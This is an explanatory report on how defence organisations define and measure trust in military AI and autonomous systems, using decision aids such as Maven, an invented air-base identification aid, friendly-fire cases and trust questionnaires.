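# Trust and risk in military AI and autonomous systems: how trust is defined and measured, and where uncertainty quantification stops

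## What has to be decided before a military relies on an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a delegated task without continuous human control. Armed forces have used such machines for decades. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of tasks they can delegate and produced many systems that only sort information and advise a person who acts. Before relying on either kind, a military has to decide what the system is for, how closely a person will be involved, who must be convinced that it works, and how much doubt is acceptable. The last is the hardest to decide, because combat conditions differ from those in development and testing.

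### AI, autonomy and decision aids

The US Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for people who test such systems, distinguishes autonomy from AI, though writers often treat them as one subject. It defines autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as one means of getting the task done. The guidebook compares an AI component to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test on their own and then again as part of a whole aircraft in flight. Similarly, a high score for software that recognises obstacles in pictures shows little about how well a driverless truck will brake when it relies on that software.

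Autonomy in weapons is much older than today's AI. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, on a ship in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, evaluates and tracks incoming missiles and fast aircraft, fires at them, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all by itself. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that some classifications of autonomous weapons even include landmines.

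The US military's Maven Smart System, a decision aid that American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, gathers intelligence from many sources (179 of them in one command in 2024) onto a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it is used to attack a target. Image-recognition software finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box around it. A user checks the label, compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike by distance, fuel and time, and orders the attack. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed roughly 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS concludes that the speed need not reduce the quality of judgement, but the exercise result covers output and staffing, and doesn't show how often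 the labels were wrong or how often a person caught the error.

The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision aids matters because they cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, while a decision aid that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore look for different safeguards. For weapons, they look to limits that people set in advance on targets, area and duration, and to a means of stopping the weapon. For decision aids, they ask whether users are able to challenge a wrong answer.

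The same equipment can be close to a decision aid or an autonomous weapon, depending on its setting. Crews can run the American Patriot air-defence missile in a manual mode, in which a person fires, or in an automatic mode, in which the system does. This is a good reason to accept the argument of *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) that asking whether AI is acceptable in war is unproductive, and that only particular systems in particular uses can be judged.

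### How closely a person is involved

Military writers usually describe three arrangements. With a human *in the loop*, the machine recommends and a person approves or rejects each action. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody supervises it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons with having a person in the loop, and its "operator-supervised" weapons with having a person on the loop.

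The operator's role depends on more than engineering. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission unaided, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage a target, which puts the operator in the loop. The operator's role may also change during a mission. Testers then have to examine the handovers, including cases where a person is supposed to step in but doesn't.

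These labels also do not indicate how much judgement the person exercises. Someone who is formally in the loop but has only a few seconds and no other source of information may approve whatever the screen shows, in which case the machine has in effect made the decision.

### An invented example: the air-base aid

Suppose an air base has a decision aid for its defenders. When radar picks up an approaching aircraft, the aid compares its speed, height, route and radio replies with what it has learned from earlier flights, then displays the label "friendly" or "hostile" with a confidence percentage. The aid cannot fire, so the defenders have about 20 seconds to decide whether to fire or hold. They may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft if they fire, or lose people on the ground if they hold and the aircraft is hostile.

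Before the base received the aid, testers ran it on 1,000 recorded approaches, 900 by friendly aircraft and 100 by hostile ones. It mislabelled 5% of each group.

| | Labelled friendly | Labelled hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Hostile aircraft | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The aid was right 950 times out of 1,000, so its makers can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But defenders have to act on one label at a time, and the two labels were not equally reliable. A "friendly" label was right in 855 of 860 cases (99.4%), while a "hostile" label was right in only 95 of 140 (68%). Friendly aircraft were nine times as common as hostile ones, so even a small error rate among them produced 45 false alarms.

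Real defenders have made this kind of mistake. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American jets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. Task & Purpose reports that one was destroyed after its crew ejected and that a missile narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times (2025) quotes the voice call that followed, "Stop shooting at us." In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack; all six crew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, while later press accounts gathered by Air Data News pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter jet. None of these accounts attributes the mistake to an AI label. The incidents are evidence that identifying aircraft is hard for people under attack, but they don't show that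 an aid would make it easier.

### Who decides, and what each has to know

Several people make decisions about such an aid before a defender acts on it. The developer chooses the data, the display, and what the aid does with an aircraft unlike any it has learned from. To make these choices, the developer needs to know where the military will use the aid, which aircraft fly there, and what an enemy might try. Militaries often fail to provide this information. The Defense Department's guidebook identifies incomplete, inconsistent or untestable requirements as a problem, and it warns that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester.

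The tester decides which conditions to try and when the evidence is sufficient. According to the guidebook, testers should establish when a system performs well, when it fails, and when its performance is still unknown, so a pass mark is not enough. For the air-base aid, that could mean separate results for night flights, radio jamming, and a damaged friendly aircraft whose transponder no longer replies.

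An approving authority then decides whether the armed forces may use the system, and for what. It has to know whether the evidence covers the proposed use and which gaps remain. How much confidence it needs depends on the system's potential benefits and what it could destroy. In the United States, the Defense Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires approval from three senior officials before certain autonomous weapons enter formal development, and again before they are fielded.

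After a system is approved, the commander still has to decide whether to use it on a given night. The commander needs to know how closely present conditions resemble the tested ones and what restrictions to impose if they differ. The operator has the least time, and must decide whether to accept a particular label on a particular aircraft. The operator needs to know which labels are often wrong and what to check quickly when one of them appears, because a general account of how the software works will not help much in 20 seconds.

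Legislatures decide what to fund and what to forbid. In 2026, for instance, a US Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Legislators need to know what a system does and what the money buys, and they need some way to check the military's account of it. Members of the public decide whether to support the use of these systems, so they need to know what the systems do in their name and within what limits. Just Security argues that neither group can do its part while officials and companies use words such as "autonomous" to mean different things.

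In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, David Tate (2021), an analyst at the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that one body of evidence cannot satisfy everyone. He disagrees with a proposal that testing should "build trust" with both commanders and operators by giving them clear data. He thinks this confuses two needs. The commander needs grounds for permitting the system's use, whereas the operator needs to rely on it at the right moments, which depends on training and screen design as well as on data. The public's needs are different again. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Passengers might well have found that information persuasive, though regulators had no use for it.

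### Trust and its neighbours

Defence organisations define trust in competing ways, but it helps to keep four ideas separate. *Trust* is a person's attitude or expectation that a system will serve their goals when they could be harmed if it does not. *Trustworthiness* is how far the system deserves that trust for a given task, set of conditions and group of users. *Reliance* is what the person does, such as accepting a label from the system. *Assurance* is the approving authority's justified confidence that the system is trustworthy enough for a stated use.

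These do not always occur together. A defender at the air base may distrust the aid but follow it anyway because there is no time to do anything else. A system may be trustworthy but lack assurance because nobody has the evidence to show that it is trustworthy. Tate compares this with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

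Trustworthiness also depends on a system's users. One of Tate's conditions for it is that the people who work with a system will dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car fails this condition, however good its software is, if its driver must occasionally act at once after hours of boredom, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to act.

"Calibration" has two senses. Writers on human-machine teams usually mean that a person's trust matches how far the system can be relied on. Writers on machine learning usually mean that a machine's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If the air-base aid displays 95% beside every "hostile" label but only 68% of those labels are correct, its probabilities are badly calibrated. A defender who has learned to discount the figure still has well-calibrated trust. Correcting the aid's probabilities does not by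 itself correct the defender's trust, because a tired defender may read an accurate 68% as near certainty.

### Risks with a number and risks without one

The 68% figure describes a risk with a known probability. An authority can respond to that risk, for example by requiring a second check before anyone fires on a "hostile" label, and can estimate how many friendly aircraft the check would protect. The figure holds only while friendly aircraft make up about 90% of the traffic and the aid keeps mislabelling about 5% of each group.

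Now suppose that enemy drones begin to copy the routes and radio replies of aircraft returning to the base, which none did in the 1,000 test flights. The aid might mislabel 5% of these drones, or half, or nearly all, and the test results give no basis for choosing among those figures. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where the probabilities are known. The aid will still display a percentage beside each label, and the screen may not show that the test results no longer support it.

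The Defense Department's guidebook lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" among the main difficulties of testing systems whose inner workings people cannot inspect. Waiting until nothing is unknown would not solve the problem, because defenders without an aid also shoot down their own aircraft. The department's directive requires the chance and consequences of failure to fall to acceptable levels while the mission still succeeds. It explicitly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a force could reach only by never engaging anything. It is easier to judge whether a risk is acceptable once somebody has measured it. Testers can sometimes do this, for example by flying the imitation route 200 times and counting the errors, but they cannot measure the risk from a trick the enemy has not yet invented.

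## What do defence organisations mean by trust?

Officials tend to ask whether they can trust a system when nobody can calculate a risk, such as the chance that an enemy will fool the air-base aid with a new trick. They use the word for many things. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, report that the US National Security Commission on AI used it 132 times in its final report, applying it to users, managers, the public, hardware, networks and strategic partners. They also cite a 2014 finding that academics had produced more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology.

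Military definitions of trust differ on whether it is an attitude to a system, a readiness to accept a risk, or the act of handing over a task. Some writers use "trustworthy" to mean that a system does its job without causing harm, and others to mean that its data are secure, so a system can meet one definition and fail the other.

### Willingness or attitude

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust between people at work as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. They studied trust partly because companies were adopting self-directed teams, where trust has to replace a supervisor's monitoring of each employee.

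Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for cheating. The employee then runs little risk, so cooperating is not a sign of trust. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust the boss enough to report it. Similarly, an air-defence gun that fired at every fast aircraft would be predictable, but friendly pilots would not willingly fly near it.

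Their definition covers only a party that the trusting person sees as acting "with volition", or by its own will. A defender who regards the air-base aid as equipment therefore cannot trust it in this sense, however good it is.

In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See dropped that limit. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. In their model, borrowed from psychology, a person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, trust shapes what they intend to do, and the intention leads to behaviour, such as reliance, if circumstances allow.

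Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but never get the chance to do so. A researcher who equated trust with use would record that operator as distrustful.

*Trust Us*, a later paper on trust in AI, identifies these as the two most cited definitions in its field and connects them through perceived risk. A person weighs their attitude towards the system against the perceived risk, and is then willing or unwilling to depend on it. A defender might accept a "hostile" label in an exercise with simulated missiles but refuse the same label when a friendly crew could die. This defender's trust is unchanged by Lee and See's definition but has fallen by Mayer and colleagues'. A commander who wants to know why defenders ignore the aid needs to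 find out whether they think poorly of it or are worried about the stakes, because better information about the aid may do little for someone who already thinks well of it.

### Definitions written for testing

People who test military systems need definitions they can use to gather evidence. Tate sets three conditions for trustworthiness: people dependably use the system correctly and, when they do, it dependably does its intended job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things.

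Doing the job and avoiding harm need separate tests. A targeting system might find every enemy tank in a trial but also mark several ambulances as tanks, which a count of the tanks found would not reveal. A system can also meet the condition about users in a trial and then fail it in ordinary use. Tate cites software for reading medical images, from before 2015, that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in ordinary clinics without raising detection rates. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, as soldiers might in a field trial.

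Razin, who also works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Alexander, of the Pentagon's operational-test office, define trust as a state in which a person gives someone or something power over some of their own goals, believing that they could not have achieved those goals better alone. Handing over that power always leaves the person vulnerable to failure or betrayal. The definition covers an operator who follows an aid's advice, a commander who switches a missile battery to automatic, and a procurement office that expects a product to meet its requirements.

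They divide trust into three types according to what the person expects:

- *Capability*: the system is competent at the task. A defender expects the air-base aid to tell a bomber from a transport aircraft.
- *Integrity*: the system will keep to laws, norms and ethical rules that the person accepts. A defender expects the aid to respect the rule that protects civil airliners.
- *Benevolence*: the system supports the person's own goal. A defender expects its designers to have built it to protect the base and friendly crews, and not merely to produce an impressive accuracy figure.

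These types closely follow ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues thought made one employee seem trustworthy to another. Flight tests can show a machine's ability, but its integrity and benevolence depend largely on what the designers intended and on who checked their work.

One difficulty with Razin and Alexander's definition is that it calls trust a cognitive state, but giving away power is an action. Suppose a commander orders a reluctant defender to follow every label. The aid now has power over whether the base survives. If the defender still believes that human judgement would do better, then by the definition's last clause the defender does not trust the aid, even though an observer would see the defender rely on it completely.

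The Pentagon's September 2025 testing guidebook distinguishes more sharply between person and machine. It describes trust as "a personal, human feature" and trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. A trustworthy system must first perform effectively. It must also be safe, secure, reliable, available and maintainable. People must be able to understand and control it, and it must report problems it cannot handle. The guidebook makes military leaders responsible for managing differences in soldiers' experience and personality through education and training.

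This division of labour is convenient for testers, but it is not clear-cut. Whether people can understand a system depends on who they are, and the guidebook itself calls for displays suited to operators, maintainers, commanders and others. Razin and Alexander conclude that testers cannot assess trustworthiness separately from a system's users, and that testing it once is not enough. Tate's condition about correct use implies the same. The guidebook's seven-page glossary defines "robot" and "metrics" but neither trust nor trustworthiness.

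### Two meanings in one office

Staff of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, also supported the office that issued the guidebook, Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments. Their briefing, *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), is dated the same month but defines trustworthiness differently, as the degree to which people can expect an information system to preserve the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of its information against the full range of threats.

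Those three terms name the standard aims of cybersecurity. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that users can get it when they need it. The definition omits whether the system performs its task, which the guidebook puts first. If a contractor encrypted the air-base aid's data, protected the data from tampering and kept the aid running day and night, the aid would satisfy this definition even if half its labels were wrong.

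Pomales and Charnetzki took their definition of trustworthiness from a glossary by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and state that the Defense Department now follows NIST's definitions. They took their definition of *trust* from the same glossary. It largely repeats Lee and See, describing trust as an attitude that a person or technology will help achieve goals amid uncertainty and vulnerability. The briefing therefore combines a psychological definition of trust with a definition of trustworthiness from security engineering. A trustworthiness rating that covers only the safety of the data does not help a defender judge whether a system will shoot down the right aircraft.

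The same slide refers to NIST's wider list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which includes validity and reliability, so the briefers don't seem to think security is all that matters. Security also affects performance, since an enemy who can alter the radar feed can make the aid mislabel anything.

The briefing then proposes a trustworthiness metric made up of checklists about how a team develops a system. The checklists cover, for example, whether future users helped to write the requirements and whether the team has specified what happens beyond the model's safe operating limits. Testers would use the answers to plan their tests. If the developers have no procedure for replacing a faulty AI model, for instance, testers would ask them to demonstrate a replacement during live testing. A careful development process is a good reason to expect a better system, but it is different from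 secure data or correct labels. An officer who hears that a system "scored well on trustworthiness" would have to ask whether the score measured the development process, the security of the data or the accuracy of the labels.

### Trust that matches the system

The usual goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's capabilities, rather than as much trust as possible. Lee and See call trust that exceeds those capabilities *overtrust* and trust that falls short of them *distrust*.

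They also described finer mismatches. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust varies when the system's capability varies. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A defender at the air base who feels "fairly confident" about everything on the screen might be well calibrated on average, but would be too suspicious of "friendly" labels and too ready to believe "hostile" ones, because "friendly" labels were far more reliable in the tests.

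In 2023 the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). According to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, no established standards existed for testing or measuring calibrated trust in AI. CaTE defines calibrated trust as a process in which people work towards an ideal state, where they place "an appropriate amount of trust" in a machine given its strengths and weaknesses, so only the person's trust changes.

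The Joint Federated Assurance Center, a Defense Department body for software and hardware assurance, treats trust as a relationship in which each party acts for the other's benefit. It coined the word "trustwillingness" for how much trust a party gives, and defines calibrated trust as the alignment of one party's trustwillingness with the other's trustworthiness, "and vice versa". This makes calibration a match between two quantities, whereas CaTE treats it as a process. Because the match runs in both directions, the machine would also need some measure of how far to rely on the person. For example, a designer could make an aid ask for confirmation when an exhausted operator enters an order that conflicts with the radar picture.

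The centre's definition of trustworthiness, "the measure of deserving/receiving trust", is harder to defend because it treats deserving trust and receiving it as the same thing. Soldiers may trust a system that often fails, or leave a sound one unused. The purpose of calibration is to find and close such gaps between the trust a system deserves and the trust it receives.

British sources are also split between treating trust as a person's state of mind and treating it as a matter of how the machine is built. *How much trust is enough?*, a teaching card on military ethics, uses a 1998 definition of trust as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because they expect good intentions or behaviour from another. This definition is close to the one given by Mayer and colleagues. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021), a policy review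 for the UK and its allies, treats trust as a matter of building trustworthy systems. Spayne (2023), in *What Does Trust Mean in the Context of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues for combining psychology with engineering, because no single discipline can answer the questions raised by trustworthiness, control and reliance.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) also devotes an annex to human factors. Its case study is a drone that can use weapons autonomously.

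### Four verdicts on the air-base aid

The air-base aid shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose its data links are encrypted, nobody has tampered with its records, and it has run without a break for a year. The defenders think of it as equipment, like the radar. They also like it, because they have watched it label hundreds of returning aircraft correctly. With only 20 seconds to decide, they have got into the habit of acting on its labels without checking them.

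| Definition | What it asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to be vulnerable to a party with a will of its own (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman) | Do the defenders see the aid as such a party? | The aid is not something they can trust or distrust |
| Attitude that an agent will help (Lee and See) | Do the defenders expect it to help them? | They trust it |
| Does its job, avoids harm, and people use it correctly (Tate) | Would the defenders and the aid together perform dependably? | Not trustworthy |
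| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (Pomales and Charnetzki) | Is its information secure and accessible? | Trustworthy |

The aid fails Tate's conditions because of how the defenders use it. If they had fired on every "hostile" label in the test flights, they would have fired at 45 friendly aircraft. Under the guidebook, the aid would do well on ordinary returning flights and poorly on "hostile" labels, and its performance against drones that imitate friendly aircraft would be unknown.

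Each verdict would change for different reasons. If the base trained its defenders to check a second sensor before firing, the aid might meet Tate's conditions without a software change. One frightening near miss could destroy the defenders' good opinion of the aid even if its error rate stayed the same. A hacker who altered the radar feed would overturn the security verdict. A new version that spoke in a human voice might lead some defenders to believe it has a will, because, as Razin and Alexander note, people attribute human qualities to machines with human features.

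A report that calls the aid "trusted" or "trustworthy" is therefore of little use to the officer who must approve the aid, unless the report also defines the term. The officer must decide whether to let these defenders fire on the basis of these labels, and Tate's definition is the closest to that question. The security definition leaves out the 45 friendly aircraft, and the attitude definition describes the defenders who would shoot at them.

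### Should specific claims replace talk of trust?

Tate goes further, concluding from this kind of confusion that design and testing cannot produce any important kind of trust. He objects in particular to the idea, popular with technology executives and consultants, that developers should "build in" trust. Designers can give a system useful features and testers can gather evidence about it, but trust also depends on the authority's judgement, the operators' training and the public's opinion.

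People who speak of building in trust often mean building in transparency, so that users can see why a system reached its answer. Tate complains that they assume the right kind of transparency will produce the right kind of trust and never explain how. Razin and Alexander review research that supports this complaint. Explanations can reduce people's trust in a system that deserves it, add to their workload, or make them rely on the system too much. Many users form a general impression of whether to believe the system instead of examining each explanation, so the appearance of transparency may reassure them whether or not the explanation is accurate. If a system performs badly, an honest explanation of how it works ought to lower users' trust in it.

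Tate wants to replace general talk of trust with a finite list of claims. Each would state who needs convincing, what exactly they need to believe, the evidence for it and how confident they must be. For the air-base aid, "defenders must be able to trust the system" might become "the approving authority needs test evidence, at 90% confidence, that the aid mislabels no more than 5% of friendly aircraft at night". Testers can disprove the second statement but not the first. Tate would collect such claims and their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

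The main argument for considering operators' feelings is that soldiers may switch off an approved system they distrust. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI makes "warfighter trust" one of its tenets, to be secured through training, testing and feedback from users. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues study soldiers for the US Army as part of CaTE's work. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), they began by trying to learn what trust in an autonomous weapon means to soldiers. They believe this trust differs from the trust in automation that researchers have mostly studied among civilians, because battle is stressful and these machines kill.

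In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues propose including the user in formal certification. The process would draw on scenario-based training and on information about a system's goals, limits and reasoning, so that designer, tester and user share an understanding of the purpose of its actions. This answers part of Tate's objection, because the evaluation would include the training he thinks is missing. It still would not give an approving authority a failure rate for the system.

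Tate accepts that operators' attitudes matter. He agrees that an aid is useless if people ignore it, that teams do worse when people misjudge which tasks a machine can handle, and that such judgements keep changing with experience. But he disputes that trust should be the goal. For an operator, he would aim for appropriate reliance, and he treats the operator's attitude as one influence on it.

Devitt (2018) offers some support for this shift, noting that people rely on online services they don't trust, even though they know the companies may share their data and reuse their pictures. A soldier under attack may have even less choice. But reliance can be measured only when people use the system, and by then a mistake can be fatal. Lee and See found that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't, so measuring attitudes can give some early warning.

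On balance, Tate's proposal suits the decision to approve a system, where vague language can hide missing evidence, better than it suits the operator's decision to rely on it. A defender with 20 seconds to decide will act on an impression formed over months, and somebody has to find out whether that impression is accurate. Razin and Alexander add a commercial reason to keep the two decisions apart. Vendors generally gain when customers trust a product more, whether or not the product deserves it, so a programme that set out to maximise trust would serve vendors better than soldiers.

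*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) points out that allies, too, must have confidence in one another's systems, and an ally may never see the test results. Lawyers often prefer to talk about control. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, observes that AI developers speak of trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what a system will do, while legal debates ask whether humans can control it. The definition by Mayer and colleagues helps to explain the tension, since it treats trust as willingness to be vulnerable *regardless* of control. When a developer asks soldiers to trust a weapon, a lawyer may think the developer is asking them to do without control.

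### Can a machine deserve moral trust?

People also trust one another for their honesty and decency, and writers disagree about whether it makes sense to trust a weapon in that way. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) relies on survey research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman into the words ordinary people use for trust. The words fell into four groups: reliable and capable, which Malle and Ullman called *performance trust*, and sincere and ethical, which they called *moral trust*. People usually apply performance trust to machines and both kinds to each other.

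Heather Roff and David Danks argue that performance trust will not be enough for some autonomous weapons. In the slides for their talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they limit the argument to machines that select and attack targets without a human operator, respond to changes in context and plan beyond their immediate goal. They expected such machines in the near future. Their 2018 paper *Trust but Verify* gives the argument in full. People can trust an ordinary tool because they can predict what it will do, but a machine that adapts its plans to the confusion of war will not be predictable enough. Soldiers would therefore need the deeper trust they place in a comrade, based on understanding that person's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks conclude that the way armed forces buy weapons, train people and deploy both prevents this trust from developing.

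Much depends on how unpredictable such a weapon would be. A passenger can't foresee every turn a skilled driver will make, but can still be confident that the driver will stop for a child. A weapon might likewise choose surprising routes but never fire outside a set area. Wood also points out that the law of war requires soldiers to be able to control a weapon's effects, so they could not lawfully use one that is fundamentally unpredictable. If that is right, soldiers may not be allowed to use the weapons that would most require the kind of trust they place in a comrade.

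The other weak point is the idea that a machine has values for soldiers to understand. Wood thinks moral words can still be useful. One targeting system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without accounting for nearby civilians, while another might hit fewer because it holds back when civilians are close. The first would score higher on a test that counted only strikes, although the second complies better with the laws of war. Wood is willing to call a system "ethical" if it consistently shows restraint when targets are unclear or many civilians could die, while admitting that the word is awkward for a machine.

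Trustworthiness also depends on the mission, so no single score for a system could be right for every force. A peacekeeping force might find a highly lethal attack drone untrustworthy because it does not suit the force's purpose, while a regular army fighting another army might trust the same drone.

Wood does not, however, believe that machines act in the full moral sense. He thinks they only execute processes and that responsibility stays with people. This makes his moral trust weaker than the kind Roff and Danks describe. Calling a drone ethical means that it behaves with restraint, and perhaps that its designers meant it to. Wood argues that when an opaque system passes enough tests, people could reasonably judge it capable, reliable and ethical, but he leaves out sincerity. A person is sincere when their words match what they think, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be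 for a targeting system.

Wood says soldiers should work with such systems as handlers work with dogs. A handler cannot know what a dog is thinking, and even a trained dog may disobey, but armies have long relied on dogs. Training matters as much as ability. For example, a hunting retriever and a guide dog will both fetch an object, but the retriever runs for it while the guide dog takes care of the person it leads. Handlers learn to sense when something is wrong with an animal, often without being able to explain how, and they remain answerable for what it does. Wood thinks soldiers need the same familiarity with an opaque system before they can judge when to "take off the leash".

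The comparison works well for responsibility, because handlers are held responsible for what their dogs do, but less well for familiarity. A handler may work with one dog for years, whereas a developer can change a system's software between missions, and an operator's experience with the old version may mislead them about the new one. An enemy will also look for situations in which the system behaves in ways its operator has never seen. Wood accepts that familiarity does not always help operators predict a system's behaviour accurately, and that they will also need some technical knowledge.

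The air-base aid makes no plans of its own, and performance trust is enough for most of what it does. But a moral question arises when a civil airliner with a broken transponder approaches the base. Whether the aid labels the airliner "hostile" or unidentified depends on how much danger to civilians its developers chose to accept. The defenders can reasonably ask whether those developers were honest and careful, even if they never ask that about the aid.

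## How is trust measured, and how good are the measures?

An armed force has to find out how much its defenders trust the air-base aid before it can decide whether they trust it too much. Researchers ask people questions, watch what they do, or record signals from their bodies. These methods often give different results, because a person's opinion of a machine may not match how they use it or how tense they are while using it.

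### Questions, behaviour and the body

Most studies measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications do so. Asking people about their trust makes sense if trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, and Scharowski and colleagues argue that a study which records only behaviour does not measure trust at all. But as Razin and Alexander point out, a questionnaire captures only what people are consciously aware of.

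Behavioural measures record, for example, how often people accept a machine's advice. Simple counts can mislead, because a defender who has already recognised a bomber will agree with the machine's "hostile" label without relying on it. Researchers can instead ask people for their own judgement first, then count how often those people switch to the machine's answer. Even switching does not necessarily show trust. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), a study for the Pentagon's operational-test office, notes that people also rely on a machine because they are bored or the task is too strenuous to do alone.

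Physiological measures, such as heart rate, don't interrupt the task or depend on what people are willing to admit, but they are hard to interpret. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, decided against heart rate for their system because it reflects stress and not necessarily trust. A defender's pulse may race because of the approaching aircraft rather than the aid. Razin and Alexander describe physiological measurement of trust as still under research, and recommend combining methods to see whether people act as if they trust a system as well as whether they say they do.

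### Three questionnaires

More than 60 trust questionnaires exist for automation, robots and computers. The best known has 12 statements. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers built it for the US Air Force. Earlier questionnaires reflected their designers' theories of trust, so Jian and colleagues started from ordinary vocabulary. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them choose 96 words. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and 30 people then judged how similar 30 of the words were to one another. The researchers grouped the similar words and wrote statements to represent the groups.

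People using Jian and colleagues' scale rate statements such as "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The statement "The system is reliable" represents a group of words that also included "friendship" and "love". Nobody in the study operated a machine, so Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and asked for experiments to check whether people's ratings and their reliance both fall when a system gets worse.

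On Kristin Schaefer's 2016 scale for trust in robots, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in each of 40 ways. *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), in the HRI Scale Database, lists all 40, including "function successfully", "know the difference between friend and foe" and "keep classified information secure". Because the answers are percentages, testers can compare some of them with the robot's record. If soldiers expect a robot to malfunction 10% of the time and it malfunctions 30% of the time, they expect too much of it. Testers cannot make this comparison for "pleasant", "lifelike" or "conscious", which are also on the list.

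The database rates published scales against 13 guidelines for building a questionnaire. Schaefer's scale meets 31% of them, and Jian and colleagues' scale meets 46%. The 2016 publication of Schaefer's scale doesn't define trust or give a figure for the scale's reliability. It also describes a 14-item short version but identifies only 11 of the items, so two research teams could use "the short version" and ask different questions. These percentages depend partly on what the publications report, so a scale with a low percentage lacks published support but may still work.

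Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, and first tried it on people with military connections as well as civilians. It has only nine statements, four about understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five about performance, such as "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds". A tester can use the two groups to distinguish a defender who thinks the air-base aid works badly from one who doesn't know what it is supposed to do. But the understanding score measures how well people *think* they understand the system, so a defender who is confident but wrong about the aid's limits will score highly.

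Razin and Alexander suggest short questionnaires during a task and longer ones before and after it, and warn that tired people give poorer answers. They also distinguish scales that produce a single score, which indicate whether someone trusts a system, from scales that produce several scores, which help explain why.

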